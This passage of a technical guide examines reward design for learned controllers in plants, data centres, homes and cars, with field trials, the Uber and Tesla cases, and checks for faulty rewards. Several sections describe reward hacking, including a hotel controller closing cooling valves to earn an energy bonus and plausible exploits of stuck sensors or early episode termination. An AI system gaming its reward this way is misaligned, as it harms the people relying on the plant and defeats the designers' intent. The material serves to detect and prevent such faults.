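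Even so, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by discarding the existing controller's data, which was about ten times as large as the rest, and training only on data from the learned controller, which had tried more varied settings. They couldn't measure how much each fix contributed because the trials were too short to run several versions side by side.

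In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) ran sensitivity tests on a trained policy for simulated compressed-air systems. They gave the policy artificial situations, such as rising pressure with rising expected demand, and checked whether its commands made physical sense.

### Sensors that drifted

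The trials also revealed faulty measurements. Some sensors stuck at one value or jumped suddenly, and some used different units from the limits. Temperature sensors drifted over months and then jumped back when someone recalibrated them.

In one case, a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, although the water should have been at about the same temperature in both places. The 45 °F limit applied to the shared pipe, so the learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. This saved energy without breaking the limit, and Luo and colleagues count it as an improvement.

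The learned correction is an improvement only if the shared sensor was accurate. If that sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F when the reading was 45 °F, and the limit no longer did what the manager intended. A controller that receives only the readings cannot distinguish the two cases. Recalibrating either sensor would also make the correction wrong until the model adapted.

### Winter cold in Google's data centres

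The method used in these trials grew out of an earlier system for Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built software that recommended cooling settings to human operators. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found carrying out the recommendations by hand laborious. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a successor that controls the cooling directly.

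That system checks each action twice. The cloud software tests it against limits that the operators defined, and the data centre's local control system then tests it against its own limits before carrying it out. The second check doesn't depend on the cloud software working correctly. Both checks can still miss a danger that neither set of limits covers.

The system has eight safeguards. Among them, the software rejects actions whose predicted effects are uncertain, hands back control smoothly, and keeps conventional rules as a backup. Operators can take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range at first, giving up some savings for safety.

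The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The comparison was with the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may have contributed. The daily alternation at the Trane sites is much better evidence, although the savings there were smaller.

One of Google's operators was amazed that the system had learned, without being told, to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Reward hacking also arises when a system finds a strategy nobody specified, but here people liked the result. An unusual action is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault. Limits that allowed only familiar behaviour would have prevented this saving.

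*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be a form of predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning and say that its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label makes little difference to reward design, because in both systems software minimises predicted energy use within limits that people chose.

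### Less airflow in Meta's data centres

In 2024, Meta described a controller that sets only how much air the supply fans deliver to the servers, while conventional controls handle temperature and humidity. Reducing the airflow saves fan electricity, and in hot, dry weather it also saves the water that evaporates to cool the air.

Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator because experimenting in a working data centre could overheat the servers. The simulator also let engineers include weather and server loads that had not yet occurred. In a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region, fan energy fell by an average of 20 percent and water use by 4 percent. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their specified range.

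The 20 percent saving applies only to the supply fans, so the percentage saved across the whole data centre is smaller. Still, the pilot ran for a couple of years, far longer than most academic trials, and letting the controller adjust only one setting limited what could go wrong.

### A weighted sum that did worse in a real heating network

The Technical University of Darmstadt has a research factory with a real industrial heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler adds more heat, and a tank stores heat for later. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a learned controller ran this network.

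The reward was a weighted sum of operating costs and penalties for temperature deviations, for switching equipment on, and for running the heat and power units too briefly. The designers set the penalty weights using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. A mask also kept each heat and power unit running for at least three hours after it started.

The learned controller did better than the existing rules on most measures in a 90-day simulation, but not in a three-day test on the real network:

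| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average runtime of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Emissions (g CO₂ per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
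| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The biggest difference in the real test was in the water temperature, which fell short of its target by more than three times as much as under the existing rules. The simulator's errors in total gas and electricity use over two days were only 5 to 6 percent, but accurate totals are little evidence that it can predict whether the water will be hot enough at a particular moment.

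In both the simulator and the factory, the controller also kept the storage tank active all the time, frequently switched between charging and discharging it, and never used the second heat and power unit. This helped keep temperatures stable but did not take advantage of changing electricity prices, which was a main reason for having the storage. Lademann and colleagues suggest three causes: the controller had no forecasts, the weights may not have supported long-term savings, and the discount factor gave later rewards too little weight.

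The way the designers measured wear may also have contributed. The reward penalised switching equipment on, so a tank that is always active incurs no switching penalty, however often it changes between charging and discharging. The reported wear measure covers only the heat and power units.

In the simulation, the average runtime of those units fell from 15.6 to 4.4 hours, still above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum. Longer runs cause less wear, but the runtime limit was a threshold, so exceeding it earned no credit.

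Three days are too few to show how much worse the controller would be over a year, and the real-world tests of the two controllers started from different temperatures. But the case is good evidence that a higher reward in simulation may not carry over to a real plant.

### Field tests in homes and hotels

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare test in which each controller ran for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. After adjusting for outdoor temperature, reinforcement learning used 20.9 percent less heat-pump energy than the usual thermostat settings, and model predictive control used 18.1 percent less. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reinforcement learning savings was wide, from 2.6 to 38.3 percent.

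Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C with the usual settings, 19.1 °C with MPC and 18.3 °C with reinforcement learning. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the benefit of a colder house, the savings fell to 11.3 percent for MPC and 8.0 percent for reinforcement learning.

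The reinforcement-learning controller learned its comfort and energy weights by imitating the existing thermostat. The weight on comfort started near zero, and the controller let the house get quite cold on the first day before raising it. The training data contained mostly constant thermostat settings, which gave little information about how much the occupants minded the cold. The weight on heat-pump energy fell to zero, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. The learned model also implied that sunshine cooled the house.

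Occupants reported discomfort three times during the month. The first report came on the second day, when the indoor temperature dropped. When they made the other two, the house was at exactly 18 °C, as they had requested for that time, so a reward based on their stated preference would have recorded no discomfort in either case.

Other field results are more favourable. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller that, over a two-month cooling season, controlled indoor temperature 68 percent better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. According to Mulayim and colleagues, energy use fell by 26 to 32 percent in a 30-day test in a Swiss research building, with no loss of comfort.

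*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that runs in *shadow mode* on 104 cooling and ventilation units, which means that it recommends valve positions while the existing controls still operate the valves. Running it this way can reveal implausible recommendations and software failures, but not whether following the recommendations would save energy or keep guests comfortable.

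The designers had already found that a controller rewarded for using less energy than a target could gain reward by closing the cooling valve, even as comfort became much worse. They removed the bonus for using less energy but kept the penalty for using too much.

The hotel's data also caused a problem much like the one at the Trane sites. Valves tended to be open when rooms were hot, because the existing controls open them when rooms get hot. For some units, an early model built from those records learned this pattern instead of learning that opening a valve cools the room.

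### A test car that waited before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

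Uber's self-driving car identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 43 mph. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The company added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not warn the operator when the wait began.

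After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as its software allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The software calculated that the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, so it did not brake hard. The operator had been looking down at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

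This rule distinguished only between a collision and no collision, although a slower impact is less likely to kill. The speed-limit rule has the same flaw, because it gives every violation the same score. Uber later changed the software so that it also brakes to make a crash less severe.

The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and also restricted how quickly braking could increase. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Full braking at the 0.92 g that police considered possible on that road might have stopped the car just in time, if the brakes had responded instantly.

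The car, a Volvo, came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

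Delayed braking was one of several failures behind the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The concern about false alarms was reasonable, because sudden braking for a nonexistent obstacle could cause more rear-end crashes. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But Uber reduced the risk from false alarms by relying on a human to react within about a second, without a warning, after long periods with little to do.

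### Cars that rolled through stop signs

Tesla made a more explicit trade-off in its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). Its "rolling stop" function let a car pass through an intersection with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, according to Tesla's filing to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

The car stopped completely unless seven conditions held. The driver had to have enabled the function, the intersection had to have stop signs on every side, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

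Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function.

A stop sign requires a complete stop however clear the road looks, although many human drivers roll through empty intersections. The designers had treated this legal requirement as something that a smoother or quicker journey could outweigh. The seven conditions were clearly meant to keep the risk low, but they relied on the car's own detection, so the car could still have rolled through if its software had missed a cyclist.

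The regulator still had concerns about stop signs after the function was disabled. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Tesla vehicles with the same driver-assistance software. The listed problems again included failing to stop completely.

Engineers at Uber programmed the one-second delay, and engineers at Tesla designed the rolling stop and its conditions. The official documents do not show that either behaviour came from a learned reward, so neither case demonstrates reward hacking. But the engineers made the same kinds of trade-offs that a reward designer makes, between false alarms and late braking at Uber and between convenience and the law at Tesla.

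### Why so few field failures are public

Very little has been published about failures of learned controllers in real plants. None of the field studies above describes an injury or serious equipment damage caused by such a controller. The worst documented outcomes are three complaints about a cold house and three days when the water in a research factory was not hot enough.

One likely reason is that few learned controllers have run real plants. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning in buildings had used a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts, and found that approximately 18 had tested their methods only in simulation and 5 had used physical hardware or a working data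 centre. By Mulayim and colleagues' count, published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totalled only 43 days before the test in Indiana.

Safeguards also stop many failures early. When limits were badly set at the Trane sites, the existing controller usually took over, and engineers then corrected the limits. This is how a trial should work, but the final savings figure therefore includes the effect of the engineers' corrections. A controller with less supervision might do worse.

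Companies also have little reason to publish their problems. The announcements from Google and Meta describe savings and safeguards but no failures. The Uber and Tesla cases are well documented because vehicle makers have to report safety defects and public investigators examine some crashes. A building owner usually has no similar duty to report a week of stuffy offices or a compressor that wore out early.

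When something goes wrong, the cause can be hard to identify. A cold room may result from a poor reward, a faulty sensor, a bad forecast or an open window. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, in which failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. Some harm, such as extra wear, may appear only years after a three-month trial ends.

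The lack of reported disasters is therefore weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. It is also weak evidence that undiscovered failures are common, since most of the real systems described here had narrow limits and a conventional controller ready to take over. For better evidence, operators would need to publish their energy savings along with how often their safeguards intervened, how often people changed the limits, and what occupants complained about.

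## Checking a reward function before training

Designers can find many faults in a reward function with pen and paper before they train a controller. The function assigns a return to every possible run, so a designer can describe two runs, add up the rewards in each and see which has the higher return. Knox and colleagues based eight checks for driving rewards on this idea, and most of them work equally well for plants.

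| Check | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Does a term reward a way of behaving instead of a result, with no good argument that this is harmless? | Fault |
| 2. Preferences | Does a run that everyone considers worse get a higher return? | Fault |
| 3. Risk | Do acting and not acting have equal returns at an accident rate nobody would accept? | Fault |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a trained controller raise its return through unwanted behaviour? | Fault |
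| 5. Missing goals | Does the reward leave out a result that matters? | Warning |
| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same result? | Warning |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until a trained controller behaved well? | Warning |
| 8. Description | Does the write-up omit part of the formula, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a run? | Warning |

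A good first check is to compare how the reward function ranks pairs of runs with how people rank them. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this the most powerful method of finding a misaligned reward. A single pair ranked in the wrong order proves that the reward is faulty, but does not show how serious the fault is. Suppose a ride service earns reward in proportion to the distance covered towards the destination. A service that always drops passengers halfway earns the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, yet Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

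Failing the shaping check is weaker evidence of a problem, because a hint that nobody has shown to be safe may still be harmless. The check also applies to learned rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that rewards learned from human feedback can encode how to reach a goal instead of the goal itself.

The loophole check normally needs a trained controller, but the designer can do part of it before training. The designer imagines a run with some unwanted behaviour and a second run in which only that behaviour is changed, then compares their returns. If the run with the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

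Double counting can be hard to see when two terms overlap only partly. A reward function for driving might penalize both collisions and repair costs. Both penalties include damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers other harms, such as injuries, and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Removing either term would lose information, so the designer has to separate out the damage to the car and count it only once.

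### What the checks found in driving research

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them, and could estimate returns for nine.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions it examines give the car that crashes a higher return. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody, but the other six are for ordinary driving.

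The table gives the estimates for four systems. CARLA is a driving simulator whose developers published a reward with it. CIRL is a controller for city driving, another controller crosses intersections, and LeTS-Drive steers through crowds of pedestrians.

| System | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Intersection controller | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
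| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The crash return printed for LeTS-Drive, −515.71, leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The paper's final result matches a crash return of −2,342.

CARLA's reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. CIRL deducted 100 points for hitting a car or pedestrian, but it gave 60 points every tenth of a second for driving at 60 km/h, so a car at that speed made up the penalty in less than 0.2 seconds.

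All nine rewards still gave a safe arrival the highest return, so a controller trained on one of them could drive well in easy conditions. The fault matters when a safe arrival is uncertain, such as in heavy snow, and the car should perhaps not set off.

Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, only those for the intersection controller and LeTS-Drive ranked parking above crashing. They calculated that the intersection controller's reward favoured driving over parking unless the car crashed more than once every 0.11 km, and that LeTS-Drive's did so unless it crashed more than once every 1.02 km. None of the nine rewards set a stricter limit than LeTS-Drive's, but by their estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far per crash as that limit requires.

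The comparison with teenagers is rough. It uses police-reported crashes, which leave out many minor bumps, and multiplies the risk for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. Even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake or to avoid changing lanes, and one penalised having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the 13 papers, eight were examined in detail, and none of those separated its shaping from the true reward or argued that the shaping was safe.

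Trial-and-error design is common outside driving too. Knox reports a survey in which 92 percent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward that way.

### Working out an indifference point

The risk check needs three runs: a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and a gamble that fails. The *indifference point* is the probability of success p at which the gamble and the default have the same return:

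G(default) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points in a crash. A completed 10 km trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and parking earns 0. The break-even point is where

0 = 10p − 95(1 − p)

which gives p = 95/105, or about 90.5 percent. That is 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Adding the 5 km before the crash gives 100 km of driving per crash. A penalty ten times the value of a trip may look strict, but it favours driving for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km.

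In this example the car gains one point per kilometre, so the penalty in points equals the number of kilometres it must drive to offset a crash. If the designer wants at least 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be about 500,000 points.

Expressing such a penalty in money can make it easier to discuss. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, for use in decisions about small risks of death. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, a reward based on that figure breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. People can compare this rate with accident statistics and decide whether it is strict enough.

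The default can earn less than zero. The intersection controller loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, so waiting until the 20-second time limit loses 1 point. Trying to cross then scores the same as waiting, on average, at about five successful crossings per crash. In scenarios where something blocks the car's view, the time limit is 60 seconds and waiting loses 3 points. If the other returns stay the same, the break-even ratio falls to about two successful crossings per crash. The longer limit therefore lets the controller crash more often and still outscore waiting in scenarios where the car can see less.

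### Severe penalties can stall learning

A penalty of 500,000 can be impractical because an untrained car crashes constantly. The algorithm soon learns, correctly, that parking yields more reward than driving, and it may then never drive enough to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its true value during training. The lower penalty is a temporary form of shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy under the final reward.

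In the example, driving earns more than parking as long as the penalty is lower than the car's current distance per crash. A car that crashes every 20 km could train with a penalty of 10, and one that crashes every 2,000 km with a penalty of 1,000. The last stages would be slow, because driving 500,000 km at 50 km/h takes 10,000 hours of simulated driving and would produce only about one crash to learn from.

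Knox and colleagues leave a practical demonstration to future work, so their reply is an argument rather than an experimental result. It still justifies keeping the true penalty in the reward people use to judge the finished controller. For very rare accidents, a separate limit on the controller's actions may be easier to enforce than an enormous penalty.

### What researchers have done since

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks. Abouelazm and colleagues consider the checks hard to apply by hand, because nobody can inspect every traffic situation for loopholes, and suggest building on software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically. Most of the rewards they reviewed were plain or weighted sums, and nine papers left out comfort.

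They also recommend penalising a short time to collision as well as collisions themselves. Under the shaping check, the time-to-collision penalty is a hint that needs its own safety argument, since two cars can come close without any harm.

The alignment score from the section on choosing weights gives the preference check a graded result. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which introduced the score, gives an example with returns of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A car with a 10 percent chance of crashing then has an expected return of 4 and ranks above a parked car, though most people would rank the parked car higher. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The one wrong pair concerns whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, even though the score looks fairly good. A designer should therefore check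 which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the score.

In the study's test, 11 practitioners chose the reward that trained better controllers 65 percent of the time without the score and 93 to 95 percent of the time with it. Scores based on 12 varied runs also closely tracked scores based on 1,200, which suggests a short list can be enough. But the task was the small grid with food and water, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure. Ranking 12 days in a real plant would take longer and involve more disagreement.

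The same score also measures how well language models write rewards. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write code for known rewards from detailed descriptions. Its code perfectly matched a traffic reward that counts only average speed. For a reward that trades speed against safe distances between cars, the score was only 0.17, even though a language model had written the description while looking at the correct code.

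Having the model choose between pairs of imagined runs, then fitting weights to its choices, gave better results in most cases. Each run was a list of totals, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown, and the runs in a pair differed in at most two totals. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.84 in one insulin task, but reached only 0.20 for the traffic reward with safe distances. No people took part, so it is still unclear how well people can judge runs described only by totals.

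### A language model's reward for a data centre

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, used a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to write rewards for cooling data centres. The model proposed several rewards, and the software trained controllers with them at the extremes of server load and temperature limits. The results then went back to the model for another round. This is an automated version of trial-and-error design, so it triggers the warning in check 7. One of the rewards, for a single server room, was

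R = 1 − |T − T*|/5 − 0.5 × P/100,000

where T is the room temperature, T* the target and P the total power of the servers, air conditioning, chiller and pumps. The code then clipped R, which means that it replaced any value below −1 with −1 and any value above 1 with 1.

The code doesn't give a unit for P. Li and colleagues mention loads of 80 and 120 kW, so watts are the only plausible choice. In watts, a total of 100 kW lowers the reward by 0.5 points, which is comparable to the temperature term. In kilowatts, it would lower the reward by only 0.0005 points, and energy would have almost no influence.

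One kelvin of error lowers the reward by 0.2 points, the same as 40 kW of power. In a room with 60 kW of servers and 40 kW of cooling, one kelvin therefore counts as much as all the cooling. Under the methods that Li and colleagues tested in this type of room, power use ranged from 1.60 to 1.75 times the servers' own. With 60 kW of servers, that range is 9 kW, equivalent in the reward to less than a quarter of a kelvin, so energy has little influence near the target.

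Clipping the reward at −1 removes the incentive to control temperature when the room is far from the target. At a total power of 100 kW, the reward reaches −1 when the temperature error is 7.5 K. With a target of 22 °C, the reward is therefore the same at 29.5 °C and 45 °C.

Higher power makes this worse. At 200 kW, the reward is the same for all errors above 5 K. At 400 kW or more, even a room on target scores −1, so the controller has nothing to learn from. The language model wrote this reward for a smaller room, but Li and colleagues also give an example of a load rising from 700 to 900 kW, at which the formula would be useless.

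Much of P is server power, which the cooling controller can barely affect. Without the clip, a fixed amount of server power would lower every run's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but the clip makes it use up the range available for temperature errors. Subtracting server power would help, and removing the clip would help more.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, the controllers kept average temperature violations below 0.2 °C, so they can rarely have reached the clipped range. Good average results like these could easily hide the fault until some cooling equipment fails. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward offers only soft protection and suggest adding a safety layer in future work.

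### Scoring a plant's reward by hand

Scoring four kinds of day is enough to reveal this fault. The table lists their scores for the room with 60 kW of servers and 40 kW of cooling. Each day has 96 steps of 15 minutes, and we assume that the existing controller keeps the room 0.4 K from its target.

| Day | Total reward |
|---|---:|
| Cooling off all day | about −96 |
| Existing controller, ordinary day | 40.3 |
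| Cooling fails for an hour, room at 35 °C | 34.6 |
| Cooling fails for an hour, room at 45 °C | 34.6 |
| Sensor stuck at 22 °C, cooling off all day | 67.2 |

The reward passes the simplest test, since doing nothing scores far worse than the existing controller. The bad day is more worrying, because an hour of overheating lowers the reward by 5.7 points, the same as using 284 kWh of electricity, which costs about €68 at €0.24 per kWh. A controller that saved a tenth of the cooling power could let the servers overheat for an hour every three days and still score as well as the existing controller.

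No operator would accept that. Li and colleagues cite a misconfigured chilled-water system that overheated an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023 and disrupted banking services. If an operator put the damage from an hour of such overheating at €50,000, the reward would need a penalty of about 4,200 points, and clipping would remove nearly all of it. A strict temperature limit with backup cooling makes more sense.

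With the stuck sensor, switching off the cooling scores higher than running it. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the formula's only temperature reading is wrong. The room needs a second sensor or an interlock. A controller trained in a simulator with correct temperatures won't learn to exploit the fault, but one that keeps learning in the real room might.

The same procedure works for other plants:

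1. Write down every term with its unit, and convert the weights into exchange rates such as kilowatts per kelvin.
2. Score a day on which the controller does nothing.
3. Score an ordinary day under the existing controller, using logged data.
4. Score a bad day, such as an equipment failure or a freezing weekend in an empty building.
5. Score a day with one faulty sensor, once with the faulty readings and once with the true ones.
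6. Ask the operators to rank the same days before they see the scores.

The do-nothing day can rule out some weights. In the Brussels house, switching off the heat pump saves the 480 kWh that the existing controller uses in a fortnight but adds about 2,330 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Any reward that weights a kelvin-hour at less than about 0.21 kWh therefore scores an unheated house above the existing controller. A reward that passes this test may still not lead a controller to heat the house, because the MPC controller left the heat pump off even at 0.28 kWh per kelvin-hour.

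Checking the Smart Buildings Challenge score against the freezing weekend would have exposed the gap. Bad days like this are easy to forget because they seldom appear in the logs, so it helps to ask maintenance staff what has gone wrong before.

Operators will find it easier to rank the days if each pair differs in only one or two respects, such as the energy used and the temperature of the coldest room. All the days should start from the same conditions, because even a safe potential-based hint can change the ranking of runs with different starting points. Where the operators' ranking differs from the reward's, the reward is usually the first thing to check, but the operators may have overlooked something, such as the price of electricity at that hour.

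### Settings that can change the ranking

A reward can pass all of these tests on paper and still fail because of how the training software handles it. For example, clipping can undo a severe penalty. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If parking earns 0, driving breaks even with parking at a million successful trips per collision. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, it breaks even at one.

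The designer should also check the conditions that end a run. Adding the same constant to every step's reward makes no difference if all runs last equally long, but it can change the best policy if some runs end early. Suppose the controller of a cooling plant receives a reward of −0.3 per 15-minute step, and the simulator stops when a chiller trips. A trip at noon avoids the remaining 48 steps, which would have lowered the total reward by 14.4 points. If the penalty for a trip is only 10 points, the controller gets a higher total by causing one. The designer should either continue the simulation after a trip or add a penalty for the hours skipped.

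Changing the time step can shift the balance between continuous penalties and penalties for single events. If the step shrinks from 15 minutes to 5 and the formula stays the same, the total penalty for an hour of discomfort triples, while the penalty for a compressor start stays the same. Multiplying continuous penalties by the step length prevents this.

Discounting can make a large penalty count for very little. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, but most of the controllers they studied trained with it. CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, so a crash five seconds ahead counted for half a percent as much as an immediate one. A designer should therefore score each run with and without the discount factor. If the two scores rank the runs differently, the controller will train towards a ranking that the operators never approved.

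## Testing the trained controller and correcting what the tests find

Checks on the reward formula can miss behaviour that nobody anticipated, so the trained controller also needs testing. Most of the tests need only a simulator and should come first, and the last two involve the real plant.

### Tests in the simulator

The designer should log every reward term separately at each time step, both in its physical unit and after weighting. If a new controller raises the total reward from −100 to −90, the log might show that the energy term improved from −60 to −35 while the discomfort term worsened from −40 to −55. The log should also include the action the controller requested, the action the plant carried out and the reward before any clipping, because a safety layer or a clip can hide a fault. A log of the reward terms does not cover any goal that the reward leaves out.

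To catch those, the designer scores the controller on measures that are not in the reward. For an office, these could be carbon dioxide, the lowest temperature in any zone, the highest power draw and the compressor's running hours. Measures like these exposed the poor ventilation in Shieh and Fu's tests and the flood risk in Hanoi. A measure loses much of its value if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until that measure looks good, so it helps to leave one or two unexamined until the end. This scoring still misses harm that nobody measures, such as mould inside a wall.

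The next test compares the trained controller with the baseline by zone, hour and season, because an average can hide one cold room. Simulating both controllers with the same weather and occupants makes the comparison fair. Ten zones, 24 hours and four seasons give 960 comparisons. If the controllers were equally good and each comparison had a 5 percent chance of making the trained controller look worse by chance, about 48 would do so. An apparent fault therefore needs checking in a second set of runs. This test can't find faults that both controllers share or that appear only in weather that the test years don't include.

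### Retraining with more capacity

A controller that passes these tests may fail after the next software upgrade. The designer can check for this beforehand by retraining with larger networks, more training steps or finer control settings, several times each, and plotting the held-out measures against the reward. If the reward keeps rising while a held-out measure suddenly gets worse, that is a warning sign. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating a smooth trend is not enough, because in four of their nine cases the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size.

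Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested their corrected rewards by training controllers on them for longer. Results were the same or better for traffic and pandemic control. In the insulin task, the controller eventually got worse when it trained for much longer than it had during the correction.

Retraining with larger networks can't rule out a sudden change beyond the largest size tried. It can also give false reassurance, because a larger network sometimes trains badly and ends up less capable than a smaller one.

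### Removing the oddity from an odd episode

When a controller does something strange, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages it. To find out, the designer can rerun the simulation from just before the strange action, with the same weather but an ordinary action in its place. Editing the log isn't enough, because a different action would have changed the rest of the day.

Suppose an office controller stops the fans from 3 to 5 p.m. every day, and the day's reward is −€40.00. With the fans running normally, electricity costs €1.20 more and discomfort rises by 0.1 kelvin-hours, which adds €0.15 at €1.50 per kelvin-hour. The reward falls to −€41.35, so stopping the fans raises it by €1.35 a day. If carbon dioxide rises while the fans are off, the reward needs an air-quality term or the controller needs a ventilation limit.

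Now suppose the controller opens and closes a valve every five minutes, even though holding it steady would raise the reward by 30 cents. The reward already favours the better action, but training has failed to find it. Changing the reward would probably be a mistake, and more training or another algorithm might help.

A lower reward after the edit does not prove that the behaviour is bad. The cold winter water in Google's data centres would have given the same result, even though the operators liked it. The cause can also be a bug in the simulator, like the one that held the plane still in River Raid. The test also depends on someone noticing the odd behaviour. It can miss two odd actions that raise the reward only in combination, if the designer removes one and the controller compensates with the other.

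### Shadow mode and a fallback

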